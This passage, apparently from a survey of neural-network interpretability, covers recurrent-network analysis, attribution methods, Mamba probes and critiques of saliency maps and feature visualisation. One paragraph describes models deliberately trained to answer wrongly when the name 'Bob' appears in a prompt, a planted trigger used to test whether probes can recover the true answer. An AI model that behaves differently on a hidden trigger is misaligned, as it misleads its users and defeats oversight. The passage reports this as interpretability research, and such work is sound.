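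With many units, a matrix of slopes replaces the single slope, and a fixed point can be a saddle, which attracts the state in some directions and repels it in others. Running the network will find the stable points, because the state settles there, but not the saddles. Sussillo and Barak therefore defined a quantity q, half the squared speed of the state, which is zero only at fixed points. They started from many states that the network visits in normal use and used an optimiser to reduce q. They also kept points where q was small but not zero, since a network that has to remember something for 100 steps only needs a state that stays nearly still for that long.

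Their main test used a network of 1,000 units with three inputs, each of which occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1. Three outputs had to show the sign of the last pulse on the matching input, so the network needed eight different memories. Starting from 600 states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use.

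To test whether the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak chose one change of memory and gradually raised the pulse's strength from 0 to 1. The network's state passed closer and closer to a saddle, then crossed to the new memory. This is better evidence than a picture of the saddle's position, because they changed the input and saw the state respond as the analysis predicted.

They deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether the method would work on harder ones. Their inputs were either brief pulses or constant values, so the network's state had time to settle. A network that reads text gets a new input at every step, so its state may never settle.

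### A line in networks that read reviews

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, GRUs and a fourth type on three sets of reviews to classify each review as positive or negative. They then set the input to zero, which is close to the average word embedding, and searched for states that hardly changed.

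They found about 500 approximate fixed points for each type of network, and these lay along a nearly straight curve. "Great" and "horrible" moved the state in opposite directions along the curve, while neutral words barely moved it. The final layer used the position along the curve to predict the sentiment. In nearly all cases, the networks kept a running total of positive and negative words.

Linearisation also shows how long the total lasts. If a displacement along a direction keeps a share λ of its size at each word, it falls to about 37 per cent of its original size after 1/|ln λ| words, which is about 1,000 words for λ = 0.999. By this measure, the slowest-decaying direction in the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, which average about 175 words, lasted about 1,000 words. The next two lasted about 100, and most directions decayed much faster.

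The group also compared the trained LSTM with an untrained one, a check missing from Elman's analysis of clusters. In the trained network, two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the hidden state. In the untrained network, the variation was spread over many more directions, so the simple structure came from learning.

The linear description is accurate for a single word, with an error of around 10 per cent, but the errors build up over a review. When the group replaced the LSTM with its linearised version, accuracy fell sharply. A linear network can still do the task well, since one trained from scratch was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM.

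A running total also ignores word order, so it can't explain how a network might handle "not bad". Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that the gated networks had a further mechanism, because they beat a bag-of-words model, which adds up a score for each word, by a few percentage points. Their results support this only for Yelp, where the LSTM was right 95.1 per cent of the time and the bag of words 93.4. The bag of words beat all four recurrent networks on film reviews from IMDB and came within 0.6 points of the best recurrent network on the third set, so the networks trained on those two sets may have done little besides keep a running total.

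*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, a 2020 follow-up, looked for the missing mechanism in a GRU trained on artificial text, where "extremely" strengthened only the next word and "not" reversed the next four. The GRU again had a line of slow points. Linearising it near the states that the two modifiers produced also revealed directions along which activity faded, within a single step for "extremely". A modifier can therefore temporarily displace the network's state and change how the next words affect the predicted sentiment. However, these effects were built into the task, and negation in real text isn't limited to a fixed span of four words.

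The line probably results largely from the task, since a network that chooses between two classes needs to store only one number. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), networks that sort text into N classes have states arranged in a shape of N − 1 dimensions, which for three classes is a triangle. A language model predicts the next word from thousands of possibilities, so we shouldn't expect its memory to be as simple.

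### Searching for passages with the same active cells

The LSTMVis tool works with groups of cells, whereas fixed points describe the whole state and Karpathy's coloured passages each showed one cell. The user selects a phrase and a threshold, and the tool finds every cell whose value stays at or above the threshold throughout the phrase. The user can also require those cells to be below the threshold just before or just after the phrase. The tool then searches the rest of the text for passages where the same cells are on, and shows the 50 best matches.

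Suppose cells 2, 5 and 9 are active throughout the selected phrase. A passage with only those three cells active ranks above one where cell 11 is also active. Both rank above a passage that shares only cells 2 and 5.

Strobelt and colleagues tested the tool on an artificial language of brackets and digits. Brackets could be nested up to four deep, and each digit gave the current depth. They trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 cells to predict the next symbol. Most cells changed mainly at brackets. When they selected an opening bracket followed by a 4, the tool found other stretches of various lengths at the fourth level. One was an empty pair of brackets, so the cells weren't simply responding to the digit.

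The tool also worked well on newspaper text, where its matches for "a very marked improvement" were all noun phrases, though they began with different words. Strobelt's group then checked this outside the tool by recording which cells were on for every noun phrase and verb phrase in a labelled collection. When they plotted these patterns in two dimensions, the two types of phrase separated. The network had learned to distinguish them even though it was trained only to predict the next word.

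The second check was necessary because, as the group acknowledged, the tool can help a user form a hypothesis but can't confirm it. A user sees only the best 50 matches, and people easily find something in common among 50 phrases. The threshold also misses some cells. A cell that marks noun phrases with a strongly negative value counts as off, even though the sign of a cell's value is arbitrary.

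The tool also gave the group some idea of how unusual Karpathy's examples were. In text and biological data, they rarely found single cells with a clear meaning, apart from cells for quotes, brackets and commas. Single cells were more informative in an LSTM trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs. Some turned on at the start of a common chord progression and off when it resolved.

### Removing words and measuring the change

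LSTMVis starts from the cells and looks for text. Deletion starts from the text, and works on any network that can read the sentence with a word missing. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, measured how far the final hidden state moves when a word is removed:

omission(i, S) = 1 − cosine(h(S), h(S without word i)).

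If "black" matters in "the black dog is running", removing it should noticeably change the direction of the final state. If the state changes from (3, 4) to (4, 3), for example, the cosine is 24/25 and the score is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04.

The group applied this to two GRUs that read the same image captions, one predicting the photograph's visual features and the other predicting the next word. The image GRU was most sensitive to nouns, less to adjectives and still less to verbs. When the group removed "pizza" from a caption and used the GRU's output to search for a matching photograph, the best match changed from a pizza on a plate to a table with salad-like dishes. The next-word GRU's scores were more even, with relatively more weight on prepositions and other grammatical words.

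They also asked whether the scores depended only on which word was missing. Word identity explained 48 per cent of the variation in the image GRU's scores and 38 per cent in the next-word GRU's. The word's position and grammatical role explained some of the rest. Removing some words changed the image GRU's state a lot when they were the subject but little when they came second in a pair joined by "and". Position and grammatical role added only slightly to the explanation when the group replaced this GRU with a plain sum of word embeddings, which ignores word order, so the image GRU treated the same word differently in different places.

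The omission score ignores the length of the state vector, so a deletion that changed (3, 4) to (6, 8) would score zero. It also counts any change in the vector's direction, whether or not the output depends on that change. This second weakness matters most for the next-word GRU, because Kádár and colleagues compared its states at the end of the sentence, when the network had no words left to predict.

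Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, measured the output instead. If L is the loss, −log P of the correct label, the importance of a word is

(L without the word − L with it) / L with it,

averaged over the sentences that contain it. (The paper prints the two terms of the difference in the opposite order, but its published scores fit this one.) A negative score means that the network does better without the word.

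They used film reviews and the same three kinds of network as in the earlier saliency experiment. When "greatest" was erased, it scored 9.5 for the bidirectional LSTM, 5.6 for the ordinary LSTM and 0.7 for the plain network. For "disaster" the scores were 3.7, 3.4 and 0.02. The group concluded that LSTMs focus better on sentiment words, presumably because of their gates. There are exceptions, such as "hated", which scored 4.3 for the plain network and 3.5 for the LSTM.

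The formula also gives higher scores to more confident networks. If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.5, the score is 5.6. An equal drop from 0.5 to 0.1 gives a score of only 2.3. The bidirectional LSTM was the most accurate of the three networks and may well have been the most confident, which could partly explain its higher scores.

The negative scores are useful for finding mistakes. One reviewer wrote that "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film" was to lower one's expectations. Erasing "best" cut the bidirectional LSTM's loss by 80 per cent, so the network had apparently treated the word as evidence of a positive review.

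Scores for single words can miss combinations, so Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal would change the network's answer. A hotel review of 120 words has 2¹²⁰ possible subsets, far too many to try, so they trained a second network to choose the words. It received a reward of 1/n if removing n words changed the answer and nothing if it didn't. In the published examples, it mostly chose sensible phrases about the rooms, service, price or location, but the method doesn't guarantee that the chosen set is the smallest. The network under study also graded the rooms correctly, on a scale from 1 to 5, only 29.8 per cent of the time, compared with 41.1 per cent for a simple classifier based on words and word pairs.

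### Relevance that skips the gate

Layer-wise relevance propagation, first developed for networks without recurrence, needs only one forward and one backward pass, whereas deletion needs a separate run of the network for every word. The method starts with the score of the chosen class and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, down to the words. Ideally the total stays the same at every layer, though the biases can absorb some of it.

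In a weighted sum, each input gets a share of the relevance in proportion to what it added. Relevance is harder to divide between the factors of a product, as the last section explained. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed a rule that gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 0.8 and the product has a relevance of 0.4, the signal gets 0.4 and the gate gets 0.

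Opening the gate still gives more relevance to the signal that passes through it, because the product becomes larger. Suppose an LSTM cell holds 0.3 from earlier text and adds i × g, with an input gate i of 0.2 and a candidate g of 0.5. The new content is 0.1, a quarter of the cell's total of 0.4. If the cell has a relevance of 0.8, g receives 0.2. If the input gate were 0.8 instead, the new content would be 0.4 out of 0.7, and g would receive 0.46. But an input that only opens or closes a gate receives no relevance, like the closing bracket in the hand-built cell.

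Arras's group tested the rule on the bidirectional LSTM that Li's group had used in its saliency experiment. They listed the words with the highest relevance for the class "very positive" over 2,210 test sentences. The top words under relevance propagation included "funnier", "charm" and "polished", but also "wall". Those under the squared gradient included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully", because it measures how sensitive the score is to a word, not whether the word raises it. For the class "very negative", the relevance of "not" was positive before words like "funny" and negative before words like "horrible".

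### Splitting the hidden state in two

Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced contextual decomposition in *Beyond Word Importance* (2018). It scores phrases and interactions between words, as well as single words. It runs forwards through the LSTM and splits every hidden state into two vectors that add up to it, with β coming from the chosen phrase and γ from the rest of the sentence. Multiplying the output weights by the final β gives the phrase's score.

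The method has to carry the split through both tanh and multiplication. For a tanh, it averages each part's contribution over the possible orders of adding the parts. If the phrase contributes 1 and the rest also contributes 1, the output is tanh(2) = 0.96. The phrase adds 0.76 if it is added first and 0.20 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 0.48.

The method splits the product of a gate and a signal by multiplying it out. Suppose a gate of 0.5 consists of 0.3 from the phrase and 0.2 from the rest, and a signal of 0.8 consists of 0.6 from the phrase and 0.2 from the rest. The product of the phrase's two parts, 0.18, goes to β. The other three terms, which total 0.22 and include those in which the phrase and the rest interact, go to γ. Unlike the rule of Arras's group, this gives some credit to words that act through a gate.

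*LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that any such split is only approximate, because the parts of a sentence interact non-linearly. The paper uses the size of the error to measure how strongly two words depend on each other.

### A comparison on subtraction and film reviews

To find out which scores to trust, we need a network for which we already know the correct ones. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019), Arras, Osman and colleagues trained single-cell LSTMs to subtract one number from another. Each sequence contained two numbers to use and several to ignore, with the useful ones in a separate input channel. The first useful number's score should rise as that number grows, the second's should fall as that number grows, and the other inputs should score zero.

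The group also removed up to three words from film reviews and measured the change in accuracy. They removed the highest-scoring words from correctly classified reviews, which should lower accuracy, and the lowest-scoring words from misclassified reviews, which should raise it. In the last two columns below, 0 is the effect of removing random words, and 100 is the effect of removing words chosen by occlusion, which scores each word by how much occluding it changes the probability of the correct class.

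| Method | Correlation with first number (ideal 1) | Correlation with second number (ideal −1) | Credit on the two numbers | Making the network fail | Correcting its errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% | 66 | 31 |
| Occlusion, by change in score | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% | 96 | 50 |
| Relevance, all to the signal | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% | 97 | 49 |
| Relevance, divided in proportion | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15% | 15 | 11 |
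| Contextual decomposition | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% | 92 | 36 |

Only the rule that assigns all the relevance to the signal did well throughout. The proportional rule, which other researchers had proposed, divides a product's relevance according to the values of the gate and the signal. It fails when these have opposite signs. For example, a gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.4 have a product of −0.2. If the product's relevance is also −0.2, the gate gets −1.0 and the signal gets +0.8. These add up to −0.2, but neither is very meaningful.

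Occlusion and contextual decomposition both worked almost perfectly when the LSTMs had to add the numbers. Arras and colleagues suggested that occlusion failed on subtraction because the networks had always seen two useful numbers in training and behaved unpredictably when one was missing. They thought contextual decomposition probably had trouble with saturated gates, which its linear approximation handles badly.

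The subtraction test is less fair to the other methods than it looks. In the usual version of the task, markers indicate which numbers to use. The group removed them because it was unclear how much credit a marker should get. A marker's main effect could well be to open a gate, so the test leaves out the kind of input that the group's own rule is most likely to miss. The correct answer is also a linear function of the two numbers, which suits gradient × input, a method that did much worse on real sentences. The group described passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method.

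### Forcing a search to choose words

All these scores explain a network's response to a given sentence. Activation maximisation is meant to create the input instead, but gradient ascent on text produces mixtures of words that cannot occur in a sentence. Poerner, Roth and Schütze avoided this problem in 2018 by using the Gumbel softmax, which they applied to the same pair of caption-reading GRUs that Kádár's group had studied.

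For each position in the phrase, the search keeps a score for every word in the vocabulary. It adds random noise to the scores, divides them by a temperature, and applies a softmax. The GRU receives the average of the word embeddings, weighted by the softmax output, and the gradient can flow back through this average to the scores. The search lowers the temperature as it runs. If two words have scores of 2 and 1, their weights without noise are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 at a temperature of 0.1. By the end, the average is practically the embedding of a single word, so an input that works only as a mixture no longer does well.

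This search produced the phrases that beat the best ones from real captions. It has no equivalent of the priors that keep synthesised images natural, so its phrases need not be grammatical. It also looks for short phrases, so it is poorly suited to a cell with a long memory, like the quote cell.

### Transformer tools on Mamba and RWKV

By the time researchers had these tools, Transformers had mostly replaced LSTMs, and researchers were designing new interpretability methods for Transformers. Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent designs published in 2023, then began to match Transformers of the same size at predicting text. This raised the question of transfer again, this time whether methods designed for Transformers would work on recurrent networks.

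Both carry a state of fixed size from token to token, but update it in a simpler way than an LSTM. One component of Mamba's state follows

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ,

where aₜ and bₜ depend on the current input to the layer. In an LSTM, the gates also depend on the previous hidden state, so each step has to wait for the one before. Without that dependence, a computer can combine many steps at once, which makes training much faster.

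*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tests three interpretability tools developed for Transformers on recurrent networks. Two read from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, and the third changes that vector.

The first method, the tuned lens, trains a small linear map for each layer to predict the next token from the residual stream. In recurrent networks, as in Transformers, the predictions improved steadily from layer to layer.

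For the second, the group trained models to answer questions wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and correctly when "Alice" did. They then trained probes, simple linear classifiers, to read the correct answer from the residual stream. They trained the probes only on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". They measured the chance that a probe scores a random true case above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The best type of probe averaged 0.78 for Mamba and 0.75 for a Transformer trained on the same data, across 11 tasks. On two of the arithmetic tasks, it was close to guessing in both models.

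The third tool was steering. The group averaged the difference in activations between answers that showed some behaviour and answers that didn't, and added the resulting vector to the residual stream. This changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the Transformer, and had little effect on sycophancy in either. They could also steer Mamba and RWKV through the recurrent state, which a Transformer doesn't have. Steering through the residual stream and the recurrent state at once had less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

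Paulo and colleagues concluded that the tools largely work "out-of-the-box". However, most of their tests involve the residual stream, which modern recurrent models share with Transformers. The tests provide much less evidence about the recurrent state, where the designs differ, and the group did not try to trace a computation step by step.

### Reading the state of modern recurrent models

Mamba's simpler update gives researchers a way into the state that LSTMs lack. Starting from an empty state, three steps give

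h₃ = a₃a₂b₁x₁ + a₃b₂x₂ + b₃x₃.

Each earlier input has a weight, so we can display the weights as if they were a Transformer's attention. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) notes that this allows methods made for Transformers to be used on Mamba, although Mamba has no explicit attention. But the weights depend on the inputs. If x₂ makes a₂ nearly zero, it nearly erases x₁'s contribution, and x₂'s weight, a₃b₂, doesn't reflect that. The rule that gives gates no credit also misses this effect.

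Some versions of Mamba read an image as a sequence of patches, so vision researchers have used the update to measure how much each patch affects the state. *X-VMamba* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) describes two methods. One uses gradients through the whole chain of states. The other, for models whose state components don't mix, is faster and calculates the influence directly from a formula.

Relevance propagation again needed new rules for products. Mamba multiplies its output by a gate, and its activation function, the SiLU, is x × σ(x), which multiplies a number by a gate computed from that same number. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* lists both products, along with the input-dependent state update, among the reasons the standard rules fail. Work on attribution for Mamba was continuing in November 2026, when *MambaLIFT* (2026) presented another method for a Mamba that processes images.

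*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) worked out how small Mamba models solve a recall task. The model reads pairs of tokens, a key and its value, and has to give the right value when a key appears again. The researchers translated the model's state back into the vocabulary and recovered almost exactly the table of keys and values it had read, although the untranslated state looks like noise. Mamba's short convolution over neighbouring tokens had learned to shift the keys by one position, which let the model find the earlier copy of the current token and output what had followed it, as induction heads do in Transformers. The models in this part of the study had learned only the artificial task, so a large language model's state may be harder to translate.

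Researchers have also started to intervene on Mamba's internal parts. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that steering a few directions in the activations consistently improved Mamba's performance. A model redesigned using the same analysis performed even better, but the researchers did not test its several changes separately.

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) examined the gate in Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, that controls how strongly each token affects the state. This gate opens unusually wide at line breaks and at the start of the text, an effect that is easy to detect. To find which units cause it, the researchers used ablation and activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal values with values from another run. Both methods carried over from Transformers, but more than one set of units could account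 for the effect. Finding units that pass a causal test therefore did not show that the model depends on those units alone.

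## Later tests of the pictures, 2016 to 2026

If a picture shows what one unit responds to, choosing a different unit should change the picture. In 2016 Mahendran and Vedaldi reported that, among methods that work backwards through an image network, deconvnet and guided backpropagation give the sharpest pictures, but these change little when a different unit is chosen. Plain gradient maps change a lot, though they look much noisier.

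### Why the sharp pictures hardly depend on the class

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) measured the effect on VGG-16, a very deep network from 2014. For each of 10,000 photographs, they chose two classes at random, made a picture for each class, and calculated the distance between the two pictures. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the other two methods. They also made a tiny change to a photograph of a panda that led the network to label it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the other two pictures hardly changed.

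Their explanation starts with an untrained network that has one layer of random filters, a ReLU and a layer of class scores. Suppose a patch of the image has two pixels, (3, 0), and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first two filters give 3 and the other two give −3, which the ReLU turns into zero. Guided backpropagation passes a signal only through the filters that fired, and those add up to (2, 0), a dimmer copy of the patch. For the patch (0, 3), the first and third filters fire and add up to (0, 2). The filters that fire on a patch tend to resemble it, so their sum does too, even without training.

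The choice of class affects the picture only through the weights that connect the filters to that class's score. In a random network, about half of these weights are positive, and guided backpropagation discards the others. For a different class it keeps a different half of the filters, but if there are enough filters, either half adds up to roughly the same picture. The plain gradient includes the negative weights too, so the filters' contributions cancel and leave noise.

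The deconvnet also produces noise in this simple network, which has no max pooling and therefore no switches. With max pooling, it reproduces the photograph too, because the largest value in a pooling window usually comes from a position where the filter fired.

The effect depends on small filters, because a small patch has few pixels to recover. A network with no local filters gave a worse copy of the image with 70,000 hidden units than a convolutional network gave with 64 filters.

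Training makes the copy of the photograph less complete. The first layer learns to detect edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later layers remove more. The result is a cleaned-up photograph, which can easily look as if the method had picked out the object. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers but gave the fully connected layers random weights, the guided backpropagation picture stayed almost the same.

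The mathematical argument is weaker for trained networks. It assumes that the units of the first fully connected layer all give nearly the same picture because their weights have similar distributions. But two units can have the same distribution of weights and arrange them differently across the inputs, so the measurements are more convincing than the derivation. The measurements, however, concern class scores, which depend on the whole image, whereas Zeiler and Fergus mostly projected single activations from convolutional layers. Their method also left out the objects in front of the grass, which it would not have done if it redrew everything. Still, the theory suggests that much of the fine detail in their pictures came from the photographs.

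### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned these doubts into a routine test. They made a saliency map with a trained network, replaced the weights of the top layer with random numbers, and made the map again. They then randomised the next layer down, and so on to the bottom, which took 17 stages for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. If the map looks the same at the end, it can't be showing anything the network learned.

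A second test used a copy of the network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. A map that explains how images relate to their labels should look different for this copy.

| Method | What it shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity of the score to each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Last convolutional feature maps, weighted by their gradients | Passed |
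| Guided backpropagation | Gradient with negative signals removed at each ReLU | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Failed |
| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel values | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients averaged between a blank image and the photograph, multiplied by the pixel values | Mixed |

The two mixed results come from multiplying the gradient by the image. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is, and the shape of the digit always shows. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation, but the positive and negative values had changed places so much that the correlation with the original map was about zero.

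Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Its output looked strikingly similar to that of guided backpropagation. They warned that people who see outlines on an object may take them as an explanation of the label because they expect one.

They reported that guided backpropagation didn't change at all under randomisation, a stronger result than Nie's group had found. In Nie's experiments, a fully random VGG-16 reproduced every detail of the photograph, while a trained one left parts out. But both groups agree that randomising the top layers, which decide between the classes, has almost no effect on the picture.

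Critics replied that the test also depends on the images. If a photograph shows one object on a plain background, maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight that object, so their similarity is weak evidence against the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, of which only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test, as the gradient did, because it highlighted the right object and gave different maps for a random network.

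This result is compatible with Nie's theory. Training a network only to classify shapes doesn't reward it for passing on information about digits, so its convolutional layers can filter the digit out. The result doesn't show that guided backpropagation can distinguish between two classes that the same network recognises.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the test's result also depends on how researchers draw the random weights. In that study, every method that left the gradient unmodified still responded to randomisation. Passing is weak evidence in a method's favour, because a method that produced new random noise each time would also pass. Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image classifier.

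### The case for synthesised images

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argued in *Feature Visualization* that activation maximisation has one advantage over collecting real examples, which is that it separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely tends to accompany the cause. The photographs that most activate a feather detector will mostly show birds, along with their beaks and claws and the sky. Activation maximisation adds a beak only if the beak raises the activation or the prior favours it.

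In one example from their article, the first image synthesised for a unit contained two eyes and edges that curved downwards, so the unit seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. They then made several images at once, adding a term to the search that rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, which suggested that the unit responded to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the unit were consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur.

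The extra term can introduce unrelated details, including eyes, because it pushes the images to be different. Olah and colleagues wrote that feature visualisation, as they called the method, would "never give a completely satisfactory understanding" by itself. In the example, the synthesised images suggested an explanation, and the photographs provided a check on it.

### Asking people to predict a unit's response

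If synthesised images explain a unit, people who have seen them should be able to predict how it responds to new photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on Inception-V1, the network Olah's group had used. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature map and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The reference images were either real photographs, included as a simple baseline, or images synthesised with the 2017 method.

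People did clearly better with the photographs. They were also more confident, and 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. Experts did no better than lay people, and feature maps picked for being easy to interpret were only slightly easier than ones chosen at random.

This task doesn't test the advantage that Olah's group had claimed. If a feather detector's reference photographs all show birds, a participant can pick the new photograph that shows a bird without knowing that feathers matter. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore designed a harder task. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a 90 × 90 pixel square in each. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to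 choose the copy that activated the unit more. Two of the researchers and 323 crowd workers took part, with 50 crowd workers in each condition of the main experiment.

| Experiment | No reference images | Synthesised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, 10 people | About 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment, 23 people | – | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment, only one reference image | – | 64% | 73% |
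| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021, covered squares | 60% | 67% | 66 to 67% |

In the last experiment, people chose correctly 60 per cent of the time without any reference images, perhaps by guessing that the main object mattered. Synthesised images raised this by about seven percentage points, and photographs did about as well. A mixture of five photographs and four synthesised images was no better. The square is rather large, since it may cover a dog's eye together with much of its face, and synthesised images should be most useful for separating the two. Still, the experiment directly tested the claim about causes and found no advantage for synthesised images over photographs.

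In the largest study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested 767 units from nine networks, using the 2020 task. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. People were right about 80 per cent of the time with photographs, and they did worse with synthesised images for every network tested with both. Newer and more accurate networks were no easier to understand than Inception-V1. Networks trained to resist small adversarial changes gave more helpful synthesised images than ordinary networks, but these images were still less helpful than photographs.

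In all these experiments, the new photographs activated the unit either very strongly or very weakly. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme photographs for two of the networks, from around the 99th percentile, accuracy fell almost to chance with synthesised reference images and fell sharply with reference photographs. Most of a unit's activations are below that level, so neither kind of reference image gave people much idea of the unit's ordinary behaviour.

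### Changing the picture without changing the behaviour

Synthesised images differ from photographs so much that a network can treat the two differently. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, used this to build networks whose visualisations have nothing to do with how they process photographs. They added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image, and used it to switch between two units. Suppose F detects feathers and D detects doughnuts. With a large constant k, the new unit computes in effect

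A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)).

If D = 2, F = 5 and k = 100, the first term is zero for a photograph and A = F = 5, while the second term is zero for a synthesised image and A = D = 2. The unit detects feathers in photographs, but a search for the image that activates it most produces a doughnut. When the group did this to the whole last layer of Inception-V1, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a small modification, they could make the visualisations show the Mona Lisa.

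A second method needed no classifier and relied on the fact that synthesised images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. The group added units with a threshold that only synthesised images could reach. In another network, this made all 512 visualisations in one layer look nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

Anyone who inspects the architecture can find these additions. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, showed that further training can have a similar effect without adding anything to the network. This training changes how a feature responds to the artificial images that the search passes through, but largely preserves its response to photographs. The search then ends at an image chosen by the attacker, though on large networks the result often resembled that image only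 partly. In one demonstration, the visualisation of a feature that detects assault rifles became a penguin. The photographs that activated the feature most still showed rifles, so Bareeva and colleagues recommend checking them. Other researchers have manipulated the top photographs as well, so this defence is also incomplete.

Most researchers study networks that nobody has tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues tested one such network, Inception-V1, by comparing how it processes photographs of a class and the image synthesised for that class. They correlated the activations in each layer and scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the synthesised images scored about 0, so an image made for "cat" was about as similar to photographs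 of cats as photographs of other things were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

They concluded that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion goes further than the test, which covered only the last layer's units and one method of synthesis. A synthesised image can contain the feature the unit responds to even if its unnatural colours and textures cause unusual activations in the early layers. People who saw such images also predicted responses to photographs better than chance, at least when the responses were extreme, so the images contain some relevant information.

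Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which inputs activate a unit most and least is not enough to predict its other responses, even with strong assumptions about the function it computes. For example, x¹⁰ and x^0.1 both rise steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 the first is about 0.001 and the second about 0.93. The proof concerns what a visualisation can guarantee, but in practice researchers usually know more about a unit than its extremes. They recommend using visualisations alongside real examples to explore a network, but not to confirm an explanation.

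### Feature visualisation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have largely followed that advice. The basic search is still the one from 2009, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains, and the 2017 techniques remain common. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses them to visualise directions in a network's activations that represent concepts such as "boat" or "horse". The images exaggerated features of the right concepts but were sometimes hard to interpret. In medicine, *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) applies the method to networks that examine tissue samples.

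Many researchers now search for images that strongly activate features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) shows synthesised images of such features alongside the 20 real images that activate them most. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) does something similar for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. One feature was most active at three points in this process. At two of them, searches from different random starts produced a human figure that matched the real examples, but at the third they produced plain, empty images.

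*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed priors may introduce outside biases, and proposes another method. *VITAL* (2025) matches the statistics of synthesised images to those of real ones, and people in two user studies found its results easier to understand than those of earlier methods. The paper also notes that the field has no agreed benchmarks. Borowski's group had argued that new methods should beat real photographs, a harder standard than beating older synthesised images.

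*LINE* (2026) uses a language model to suggest concepts, generates images of them, and keeps the ones that activate the unit, all without using gradients. The images are easy to interpret, but they often activate the unit less than those from one of the gradient methods. The paper attributes this to gradient methods exploiting meaningless noise. The search can also miss the right concept, as it did for a unit that responds to graduation gowns, because none of the starting labels were related to them.

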